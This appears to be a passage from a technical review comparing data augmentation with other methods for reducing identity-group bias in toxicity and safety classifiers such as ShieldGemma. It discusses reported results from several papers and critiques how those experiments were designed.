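| Harm | PR AUC, original test set | PR AUC, counterfactual test set | Score variance across swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −1.8% | +13.9% | −66.2% |
| Violence | −0.1% | +12.8% | −61.9% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different gains on the counterfactual set, 13.7% and 11.0%.) These are all relative changes, and Sturman and colleagues did not publish the PR AUCs themselves. They also gave no results for toxicity or sexual content. They reported no confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge whether a 1.8% loss is more than noise.

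Variance squares the differences between scores, so the 66.2% fall in variance corresponds to a fall of only about 42% in the standard deviation. That is still substantial, and some individual scores changed a lot. The hate score for a question about advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request to write a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. Sturman and colleagues picked these examples as successes, but the examples show that the method can correct errors in both directions.

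The counterfactual test set contains versions of the same texts for different groups, so a model that scores harmless text about one group above harmful text about another gets a lower PR AUC on it. A fairer model should therefore do better on this test set. But the corrected ensemble, unlike the first version, was trained on text from the same generation process, which gave it an advantage unrelated to fairness. The researchers also don't say whether they kept all versions of a sentence together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the corrected ensemble was trained on other versions of some test sentences.

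Even with the loss on ordinary text, the corrected ensemble had a higher PR AUC than the best single classifier it was built on, by 32.4% for hate and 57.2% for violence. Part of that lead must be because the ensemble, unlike the older classifiers, was trained on the new policies.

### Separating augmentation from reweighting

The corrected version of the ensemble added both swapped copies and reweighting to the first version. Sturman and colleagues did not train a version with only one of the two, so their main results don't show how much each contributed.

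Their appendix has the nearest thing to a test. They varied λ for safe text while holding the other settings constant, and measured the change in score variance across swaps on safe text:

| λ for safe text | Change in variance |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | +2,045% |
| 0.05 | +850% |
| 0.10 | +388% |
| 0.50 | −8% |
| 1.00 | −30% |

At λ = 0.01, the extra safe examples have almost no weight, but the training set still contains all the swapped copies. The variance at this setting was about 21 times its reference value, which is presumably the variance of the first version. At first sight, this suggests that the copies did not help and that reweighting produced all of the improvement.

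That conclusion goes too far, because the extra unsafe examples kept their weight throughout. With a low λ for safe text, training included many added harmful sentences about the groups and few added harmless ones, which could easily have raised the model's scores for harmless text about those groups. A fair test of augmentation alone would set both values of λ to zero. The experiment does show that uneven reweighting can outweigh the benefit of balanced copies.

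The results for unsafe text are also incomplete. In the appendix, the researchers tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.05. Variance fell as λ rose, but only from 116% to 82% above the reference value.

They tested β on unsafe text about sexual orientation, where the gap between average scores was 0.122 at β = 1, 0.118 at β = 10, 0.074 at β = 50 and 0.070 at β = 500. The improvement levelled off because, under the formula, if two groups' errors differ by 0.12, the draw at β = 50 already takes about 400 examples from the worse group for every one from the other, and a higher β can hardly change the mix.

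None of these tests reports PR AUC, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost for each gain in fairness. The two methods probably also depend on each other. Reweighting can only draw existing examples, so if the data has only a few harmless sentences about a group, it will repeat them many times. Swapped copies give it more examples to draw from.

### Altered copies of false positives

Generated examples don't have to make sense. In *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) replaced words in harmless tweets at random. They studied bias against writers rather than against the groups a text mentions. A separate model used each tweet's dialect to estimate whether its author was African American, Hispanic, Asian or White.

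The method collects every harmless tweet in a validation set that an ordinary toxicity classifier flags as toxic, whichever community the tweet comes from. To alter each tweet, a program finds the word that most affects a second classifier's confidence, replaces it with a random word, and repeats this until the second classifier changes its decision. In a tweet praising a footballer's goal, for example, "officialise" replaced a swear word. The researchers then add the altered tweets to the training data as non-toxic examples and retrain the toxicity classifier.

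They tested four choices of second classifier on three collections of tweets. These are the results for a simple neural network, averaged over ten runs, with the range covering the four choices:

| Collection | Communities | False positive rate before | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | African American, Hispanic, Asian | 0.207 | −5.8% to −10.5% |
| Davidson | White | 0.095 | −5.3% to −10.8% |
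| Founta | African American, Hispanic | 0.164 | −9.8% to −12.8% |
| Founta | White, Asian | 0.021 | −18.1% to −19.0% |
| HatEval | African American, Hispanic | 0.322 | −7.7% to −10.6% |
| HatEval | White, Asian | 0.133 | −2.0% to −7.5% |

False positive rates fell for both sets of communities in every collection, while overall F1 changed by between −0.7% and +2.4%. Shrestha and Srinivasan require a method to reduce the gap without making any community worse off, which is stricter and more sensible than only requiring a smaller gap. However, they report averages for each set of communities after retraining, so the rate could have risen for one community even though the average fell. Before the correction, African American writers had the highest false positive rate in all three collections, at 0.239, 0.180 and 0.389.

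The improvements are small in absolute terms. In the Davidson tweets, the gap between the two sets of communities shrank from 11.2 percentage points to about 10. One reason may be that the method adds very little text. Based on the published error rates, it would add roughly 80 altered tweets to the 15,600 training tweets in Davidson, 220 to the 8,400 in HatEval, and 400 to the 62,600 in Founta.

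They then tried four pretrained transformers. Across all five kinds of model, 48 of 60 combinations met their standard, which allows F1 to fall by up to 5% and requires the gap to shrink by at least 4%. For the transformers, whose gaps started between 0.12 and 0.28, a 4% reduction is only about 0.005 to 0.011. Baldini and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone could move a gap by 0.05 even on a large dataset, so some of the successes may be luck. The largest model, BERT-large, failed most often. In one of its failures, the gap in the Davidson tweets narrowed by 7.5% because the false positive rate rose by 20.2% for White and Asian writers and only 2.5% for African American and Hispanic writers.

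The experiment lacks an obvious control, which is to add the same wrongly flagged tweets unchanged, with the correct non-toxic label. Without it, we cannot tell whether the random replacements helped or whether any extra harmless tweets would have worked as well. The replacements might even hurt, since they often remove the word that caused the mistake. The baseline that Shrestha and Srinivasan call counterfactual data augmentation adds the wrongly flagged tweets with the label "toxic", so its poor results are not evidence about identity swaps.

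### Replies to hate speech as harmless examples

Counter-narratives, which are fact-based replies to hateful remarks, are another source of harmless text about identity groups. In *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022) added 7,219 counter-narratives from two existing collections to their own dataset, ToxicBias. Their task was to detect social bias (prejudice or stereotypes about a group) rather than toxicity. They count "All Asian people are bad drivers" as biased even though it contains no abuse.

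ToxicBias has 5,409 comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, all of which raters had marked as attacks on an identity. About 80% of them are biased, so a model can do fairly well by calling every mention of a group biased. Adding the counter-narratives lowers that share to about 34%. Of the added examples, 4,996 are about Muslims and only 352 are about Black people.

| Group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
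|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.48 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.49 → 0.97 |
| Jewish people | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.93 | 0.49 → 0.91 |
| LGBT people | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0.93 |
| Muslims | 0.82 → 0.96 | 0.82 → 0.97 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Women | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.93 |

Every measure improved for every group, and F1 for the best BERT model rose from 0.64 to 0.86. The model also stopped labelling "Quran is a holy book" as religious bias. These gains may not be real, but if they are, they are the largest from augmentation in this literature.

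Sahoo and colleagues don't make clear whether they also added counter-narratives to the test set, but their figures suggest they did. After augmentation, one of their BERT models had an average precision and recall of 0.86. On a test set that is 80% biased, that would mean an accuracy of about 0.91, but they report 0.87, which fits a set that is about two thirds neutral. If the test set did contain counter-narratives, the model could score well by recognising the style of a careful, factual reply, without having learned anything about harmless forum comments.

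### Generated toxic text

Most toxicity datasets have too few toxic examples, so some researchers generate more. This can improve overall accuracy while making identity bias worse, because each new toxic sentence that names a group increases the share of comments naming that group that are toxic. If 40 of 100 comments containing a term are toxic, adding 60 generated toxic comments that contain it raises the share from 40% to 62.5%.

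Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, trained small text generators to write toxic examples, partly because language models tend to refuse or produce something bland. Training alternates between two kinds of step. The first pushes the generator's output away from neutral sentences, which are the only text a language model supplies. The second trains the generator to produce text that another network classifies as real toxic examples.

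They tested the method on four hate speech datasets, using half of the training data and replacing the rest with generated examples. The table shows the average F1 across all classes:

| Added text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| Mistral, shown real examples | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Translation to German and back | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| ToxiGAN | 55.2 | 57.3 |
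| The real toxic examples | 54.8 | 57.6 |

ToxiGAN added about two points, roughly as much as real examples did. GPT-4o added almost nothing, and on HateXplain, where the labels include hate based on race, religion and gender, it lowered BERT's F1 from 41.6 to 38.4. Li and colleagues suspect that its safety training made the text milder. One of its supposed examples of religious hate was "Allow Muslims to have unrestricted participation of Muslim women in politics." The sentence is clumsy but harmless, and labeling it as hate teaches a classifier to associate mentions of Muslims with hate, which is the kind of association Dixon and colleagues had set out to remove.

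These results don't show whether ToxiGAN helps or harms identity groups, because Li and colleagues report no group measures and describe a fuller fairness assessment as beyond their scope. One reason to expect some harm is that HateXplain already has few harmless sentences about marginalised groups, and more toxic examples would make that imbalance worse. Reichert and colleagues' experiment suggests that adding attacks can cause more false alarms about identity groups but also helps a model catch real attacks on them. A safer design would pair each generated attack with a harmless sentence about the same group, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

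### What developers publish about current safety classifiers

Google used identity swaps in ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes in unusual detail how the team made the training data. Google's Gemini model first wrote 50,000 user inputs and 50,000 exchanges, spread evenly over topics, uses and kinds of harm. One language model then criticised batches of these examples, and another wrote 20,000 more that were meant to be more varied or more difficult. The team added 14,000 examples from a public dataset by Anthropic.

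The team then selected 15,000 texts for human labelling by grouping similar texts and favouring those that were hardest for an earlier model to classify. Three people labelled each text, and the majority label was kept. Labelling texts by the instructions that produced them would have introduced errors, since a request for hate speech sometimes yields something harmless, such as a complaint about bad-tempered chefs.

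The ShieldGemma team then added identity swaps to the 10,500 examples set aside for training. A language model looked for terms such as "male" or "Japanese", the program picked another term at random from the same category, and a language model rewrote the sentence with the new term, keeping the meaning the same and the grammar correct. Human reviewers checked all the copies and removed the bad ones, and the rest kept their original labels. Sturman and colleagues used human reviewers only for the copies that Gemini had flagged.

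The ShieldGemma team did not publish results for a model without the swaps, or say how many copies they added. On two outside test sets, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average PR AUC about 0.11 higher than that of LlamaGuard 1, a safety classifier from Meta. But that gap reflects every difference between the two models, and the comparison doesn't separate identity groups. The team acknowledges that ShieldGemma may still give different labels when the identity group changes, which they attribute to bias in the pretraining data.

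Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma reports fairness results in a single sentence, stating that the models "met internal guidelines". It doesn't describe the guidelines or give scores for any group. The closest public evidence is therefore the ensemble experiment, from a paper that three of ShieldGemma's contributors co-wrote. That experiment swapped identities in a similar way, but it also used reweighting and a very different model, so its figures can't substitute for the missing scores.

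The successor, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), checks images instead of text. Its developers generated images to train it. Google repeats the statement about internal guidelines on the model card, again without giving figures in the results.

Newer text classifiers make such figures more useful but harder to produce. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, released in June 2026 and built on one of Google's Gemma models, lets customers supply their own safety policies. The same sentence can need different labels under a policy that bans insults and one that bans all discussion of religion. A fairness result under one policy may not hold under another, so customers would have to repeat the swap tests with their own policy.

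## How augmentation compares with other ways of reducing the gaps

Augmentation changes the training data and leaves the rest of the process alone. Developers can also change how much each comment counts in training, which words the model reads, which labels it learns from, what the training optimises, or where a site sets its threshold. Each option has different requirements:

| Method | Identity information needed | Retraining | Extra data |
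|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | List of terms | Yes | Copies or new text |
| Reweighting | List of terms, or group labels on the training comments | Yes | None |
| Group DRO | Group labels on all training comments | Yes | None |
| Word dropout | List of terms | Yes | None |
| Fine-tuning on cleaner labels | None | A second, shorter round | Carefully labelled comments |
| Joint optimisation | Group labels on the training comments | Yes | None |
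| Group thresholds | The group each new comment mentions | No | Labelled comments for choosing the thresholds |

### Weighting the comments already in the data

Reweighting aims at the same balance as adding harmless text, but adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues multiply the training loss of each comment by a weight:

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Here z is the identity term and y is the label. P(y | z) is the share of comments containing z that have label y, and Q(y) is the share that would have label y in unskewed data. By their count, 868 of the Wikipedia comments contain "gay" and 57.4% of those are toxic. If the target is the overall toxicity rate of 9.6%, each toxic comment with "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17, and each harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, so the weighted toxicity rate is 9.6%.

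Zhang and colleagues prove that the weighted loss on the skewed data equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the unskewed data. They assume that a comment's chance of entering the skewed data depends only on its label and its identity term, and that toxicity is unrelated to identity in the unskewed data.

Reweighting avoids the nonsense copies and wrong labels that swapping can produce. But it reduces the influence of real attacks on gay people to a sixth, whereas rebalancing leaves them at full weight. Reweighting also can't supply new contexts. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) argues that when a label and an attribute are highly correlated, reweighting can need a larger sample than counterfactual copies to find the right model. This advantage depends on how closely the copies resemble real text about the other group.

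### Training for the worst-off group

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise max over g of (1/N_g) · Σ loss(i), summed over the N_g comments i in group g

Augmentation has no such feedback, because developers choose the copies before training starts, when they don't know which groups the classifier will serve badly. But Group DRO needs a group label for every training comment. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes a less demanding method that freezes a trained model and retrains only its last layer on a held-out set with equal numbers from each group, with results similar to Group DRO's.

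Surana compared standard training with reweighting and Group DRO, using a compact BERT and 160,000 training comments from Civil Comments. The groups combined identity and label, so toxic and harmless comments about Muslims, for example, formed separate groups. For reweighting, each comment's weight was inversely proportional to the size of its group, capped at 50. This corrects more drastically than Zhang and colleagues' formula because it is meant to give every group the same total influence.

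Overall ROC AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with Group DRO. Both methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities, which means fewer harmless comments about them outscored toxic background comments. For Muslims, it rose from 0.823 to 0.910 and 0.894. The test set had enough toxic comments to measure the opposite error for only four groups:

| Comments about | BPSN AUC, standard | Reweighted | Group DRO | BNSP AUC, standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
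|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Christians | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Men | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |

In all eight comparisons, BNSP AUC fell by more than BPSN AUC rose. For comments about women, reweighting raised BPSN AUC (harmless comments about the group) by 0.060 and lowered BNSP AUC (toxic comments about the group) by 0.102. Subgroup AUC stayed about the same, so neither method made the classifier better at separating toxic from harmless comments within a group. Both methods mostly lowered the toxicity ranking of the group's comments, harmless and toxic alike. Augmentation might do the same, but Surana did not train an augmented model.

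The Group DRO results are weak evidence about the method itself. Background comments ended up with 83% of the group weight, although the method is supposed to give more weight to groups with high losses. This is probably because the program updates the weights after every batch of 16 comments. Nearly every batch contains background comments, but only about one in ten contains a comment about gay and lesbian people. The group labels were probably incomplete too. The group sizes suggest that Surana sampled from all 1.8 million comments and treated those nobody had checked for identities as background.

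### Effects on confidence scores

A site that relies on the score itself, not just the ranking, also needs good calibration. Under standard training, the calibration error for comments about white people was 0.077 higher than for background comments. Reweighting widened that difference to 0.232, possibly because large weights on a few comments led the model to memorise them and become overconfident. Group DRO shrank the difference to 0.017, but only because the background error rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

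These errors affect sites where software handles the clear cases and moderators review the uncertain ones. Surana simulated this by setting aside the comments on which each model was least confident. With standard training, the error rate was 5.35% on all comments and 0.75% on those left after 30% were set aside. With Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as more were set aside, so the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

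Even the standard model gave much less protection to some groups. Its error rate for comments about white people was 19.9 percentage points above the background rate before the 30% cut and still 11.4 points above it afterwards, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. Retraining made some of these mistakes worse. The harmless comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" scored 0.68 with standard training, 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with Group DRO.

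### Hiding associated words during training

Swapping "gay" for "straight" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, including words that tend to appear near "gay". A pretrained model may still associate those words with the identity. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, try to break this association with D-BIAS, which masks identity terms in the training comments along with the words that often appear near them.

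To find the companions, they compute normalised pointwise mutual information for each word w and identity term a:

nPMI(w; a) = log[p(w, a) / (p(w) · p(a))] / (−log p(w, a))

A word's normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI) with an identity term is 0 if the two appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if a word occurs in 1% of comments, "gay" in 0.5%, and both in 0.1%, they co-occur 20 times as often as chance predicts, and their nPMI is about 0.43. D-BIAS masks every word whose nPMI with any identity term reaches a cut-off, which the researchers chose by accuracy on validation data.

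They fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments five times with each method. The false positive rates below are averages across identity terms:

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Identity terms masked | D-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, templates | 7.31% | 7.69% | 1.81% |
| Accuracy, templates | 95.88% | 95.80% | 96.59% |
| False positive rate, real comments | 3.55% | 3.44% | 1.69% |
| Accuracy, real comments | 98.43% | 98.44% | 98.05% |

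Ordinary BERT flagged nearly every harmless template containing "gay" or "homosexual". D-BIAS cut this false positive rate to about 30% for "homosexual". For "gay", the paper gives both 38% and 18%, either of which is a fall of more than 60%. The 18% figure fits better with the reported accuracy of 83% on "gay" sentences, because half the templates are toxic and a false positive rate of 38% would cap accuracy at 81%.

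Masking the identity terms in the training data barely reduced the gaps by itself. The test sentences still contained the terms, and BERT had learned their meanings before fine-tuning, so it could still apply to them what it learned from the remaining words. Garg and colleagues' blindness method avoids this by also masking terms at test time.

Accuracy rose only on the templates. On real comments that mention an identity, average accuracy fell from 90.68% to 89.77% even though the false positive rate halved, so D-BIAS must have missed more attacks. This is unsurprising because the words it hides for "gay" include "sucks", "die" and "racist" as well as "lesbian" and "sexuality", and a classifier needs some of them to recognise abuse. Panda and colleagues did not compare D-BIAS with augmentation.

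### Correcting the labels

Augmentation copies labels, so it also copies the raters' mistakes. Suppose raters wrongly mark 30 of 100 harmless comments about gay couples as toxic, but only 5 of 100 similar comments about straight couples. If a program swaps the terms in both directions and keeps the originals, each group has 200 comments, 35 of them wrongly marked. The error rate is now 17.5% for both groups, so the labels no longer favour one of them, but a classifier trained on this data learns to flag harmless comments about either. Adding real harmless text lowers the share of wrong labels without removing them. If the same raters also labelled the test set, a classifier that had overcome the problem would have some of its correct predictions counted as errors.

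Better labels are the direct remedy, but they cost money, so developers might have only a few. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato tested ways of combining a small set of good labels with a large set of worse ones in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021). They trained BERT models on half of Civil Comments, stopped training early so that the models would make mistakes, and used them to relabel most of the other half. This gave 878,620 comments with machine-made labels and 46,232 with the original human labels.

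Training on all the data, or on the human labels alone, gave a ROC AUC of 94.2% to 94.3%. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the human labels raised it to about 94.9% and gave the best subgroup and BPSN AUCs. But the methods rank in the same order on those two measures as on overall AUC, so the subgroup and BPSN gains may simply reflect a more accurate classifier.

Nanda and colleagues measured how often a harmless comment about an identity group scored higher than a harmless background comment. An unbiased classifier would have a rate of 50%. Every model they trained had a rate between 67.7% and 68.2%, and the rate was lowest for the model trained only on the human labels. Fine-tuning improved the group AUCs but left nearly all of the upward shift in the scores of harmless comments about identity groups.

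The experiment can't show what unbiased labels would achieve. Its "clean" labels are the ordinary crowd labels of Civil Comments, which may reflect the annotators' prejudices, and its "noisy" labels come from models imitating those labels. The benefit was also smaller when the noisy labels were slightly better. Fine-tuning then improved AUC by only 0.1 points over training on everything, compared with 0.6 with the worse labels.

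### Optimising accuracy and fairness together

A developer who adds swapped copies gets one classifier, with whatever balance of accuracy and fairness results. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, train for a whole range of balances at once. Their fairness loss, called GAP, is the squared difference between two groups' losses:

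GAP = (WCE₁ − WCE₀)²

WCE is the usual training loss with more weight given to the rarer label. The full objective is α · WCE + (1 − α) · GAP. The classifier is trained only for accuracy when α = 1 and only for equality when α = 0, which it could achieve by being equally bad for both groups.

A second network learns to produce the classifier's weights for any α, so the developer can see the trade-offs before choosing. Producing five classifiers this way took about 260 minutes, compared with 500 for training each separately. Augmentation offers no comparable control, though a developer could train several models with different numbers of copies.

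Gupta and colleagues tested the method on tweets, comparing people who write in African American English with people who write in standard American English, and on comments from Civil Comments about men and women. Without the fairness loss, BERT had an overall accuracy of 88.84% on the tweets and 84.68% on the comments, with differences between groups of 5.88 and 3.88 percentage points. At the same overall accuracy, training with GAP left differences that were 0.9 points smaller on the tweets and 1.5 points smaller on the comments than training with a loss that equalises missed toxic posts. Lowering α reduced both the difference and overall accuracy, but with GAP accuracy fell only modestly.

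Equal accuracy is a doubtful goal where the labels are biased. Raters marked 96% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 75% of the others. By those labels, a classifier that flagged every tweet in African American English would be 96% accurate on them, well above BERT's roughly 85%. A developer could narrow the accuracy gap by flagging more harmless tweets in the dialect. The method's extra weight on the rarer label should discourage this, but accuracy alone would not reveal it. Identity swaps wouldn't help with these labels either, because dialect can affect the whole tweet, not just a term that a program can replace.

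### A separate threshold for each group

In the ten invented comments, a threshold of 0.95 clears both harmless mentions of a group but misses two of the three insults caught at 0.5. If the site applies the higher threshold only to comments that mention a group, it clears both mentions and still catches all three insults. However, the site would also let through a comment attacking a group if that comment scored 0.92.

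Group thresholds need no access to the model, so a site can use them with a commercial service that it can't retrain. It can also aim for a particular false positive rate and change it later. But the software must identify which group each new comment mentions, and mistakes lead to the wrong threshold. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) notes that when the group is known, separate thresholds are the most accurate way to equalise the share of each group that a classifier flags. Equalising both false positives and missed attacks also requires some randomness, so two identical comments could receive different decisions.

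Baldini and colleagues applied two such adjustments to their fine-tuned language models. The first randomly flips some yes-or-no decisions, using calculated probabilities, so that the error rates match, but developers can't control how much accuracy is lost. The second transforms the scores and lets developers choose how large a gap to accept. In one case, involving comments that mention religion, it halved the gap in error rates while accuracy fell by 2%.

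Group thresholds worked poorly in Surana's results. On the standard model, the gap in total error between comments about white people and background comments fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for comments about Muslims widened from 9.3 to 11.2. Surana attributes this to harmless comments with very high scores. Moving a threshold trades false positives against missed attacks, so it can equalise either rate, but it can't bring total error down to the background level if the model ranks a group's comments badly. Subgroup AUC, which measures that ranking, was only 0.763 for white people. Improving it requires a better model, which augmentation could in principle provide.

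Language models that judge toxicity from instructions can also be corrected without retraining. *When to Invoke* describes one such method, FairToT, which reduced differences between groups on three datasets.

### Tests on the same model and data

Few studies compare augmentation directly with an alternative. Garg and colleagues compared it with logit pairing and blindness. Zhang and colleagues tested their reweighting method against added text and gender swaps on three datasets, and concluded that it reduced bias about as well without new examples.

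The broadest comparison is by Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*. They fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw's data and tried several corrections. One was identity swapping. Another added altered copies of toxic comments until each group had the same toxicity rate. A third removed the directions in the model's internal representation that encode gender, race or religion. For each of the three models and three kinds of identity, they counted a method as successful if it improved the gaps in false positive rate, true positive rate and AUC:

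| Correction | AUC, ALBERT | AUC, BERT | AUC, RoBERTa | Successes out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.851 | |
| Identity swaps | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.873 | 7 |
| Extra toxic comments | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.842 | 2 |
| Swaps and extra toxic comments | 0.803 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 5 |
| Directions removed after fine-tuning | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | 5 |

Swapping did best and was the only one of these corrections that didn't lower AUC. Its largest effect was on religion, where RoBERTa's gap in true positive rates fell from 0.160 to 0.003. It failed on race for two models. With RoBERTa, the gap in false positive rates between racial groups grew from 0.003 to 0.018, and the gap in true positive rates from 0.011 to 0.038. Removing the directions after fine-tuning narrowed many gaps because it reduced the classifiers to guessing. Removing them before fine-tuning hardly changed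 AUC and mostly failed to improve fairness.

However, the test favoured swapping. Elsafoury and colleagues built the test set with the same word replacements that they used to augment the training data, so that every group would have the same sentences. Swapping also enlarged the training set from about 160,000 comments to 382,212, and they did not train a model on an equal number of ordinary comments for comparison. The AUCs in the table also appear to come from the swapped test set, so they don't show how the augmented models performed on ordinary comments. When Wang and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant and measured error rates on real comments about Black and white people, swapping widened the gaps.

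No published study appears to test augmentation against Group DRO, D-BIAS, fine-tuning on cleaner labels, GAP or group thresholds with the same toxicity classifier and the same real comments, though these comparisons would matter most to a developer. Results from separate papers can't replace them because the models, test sets and fairness measures all differ. The experiments would not need much computing time. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned and tested BERT on the Wikipedia comments in little more than an hour on one graphics processor.
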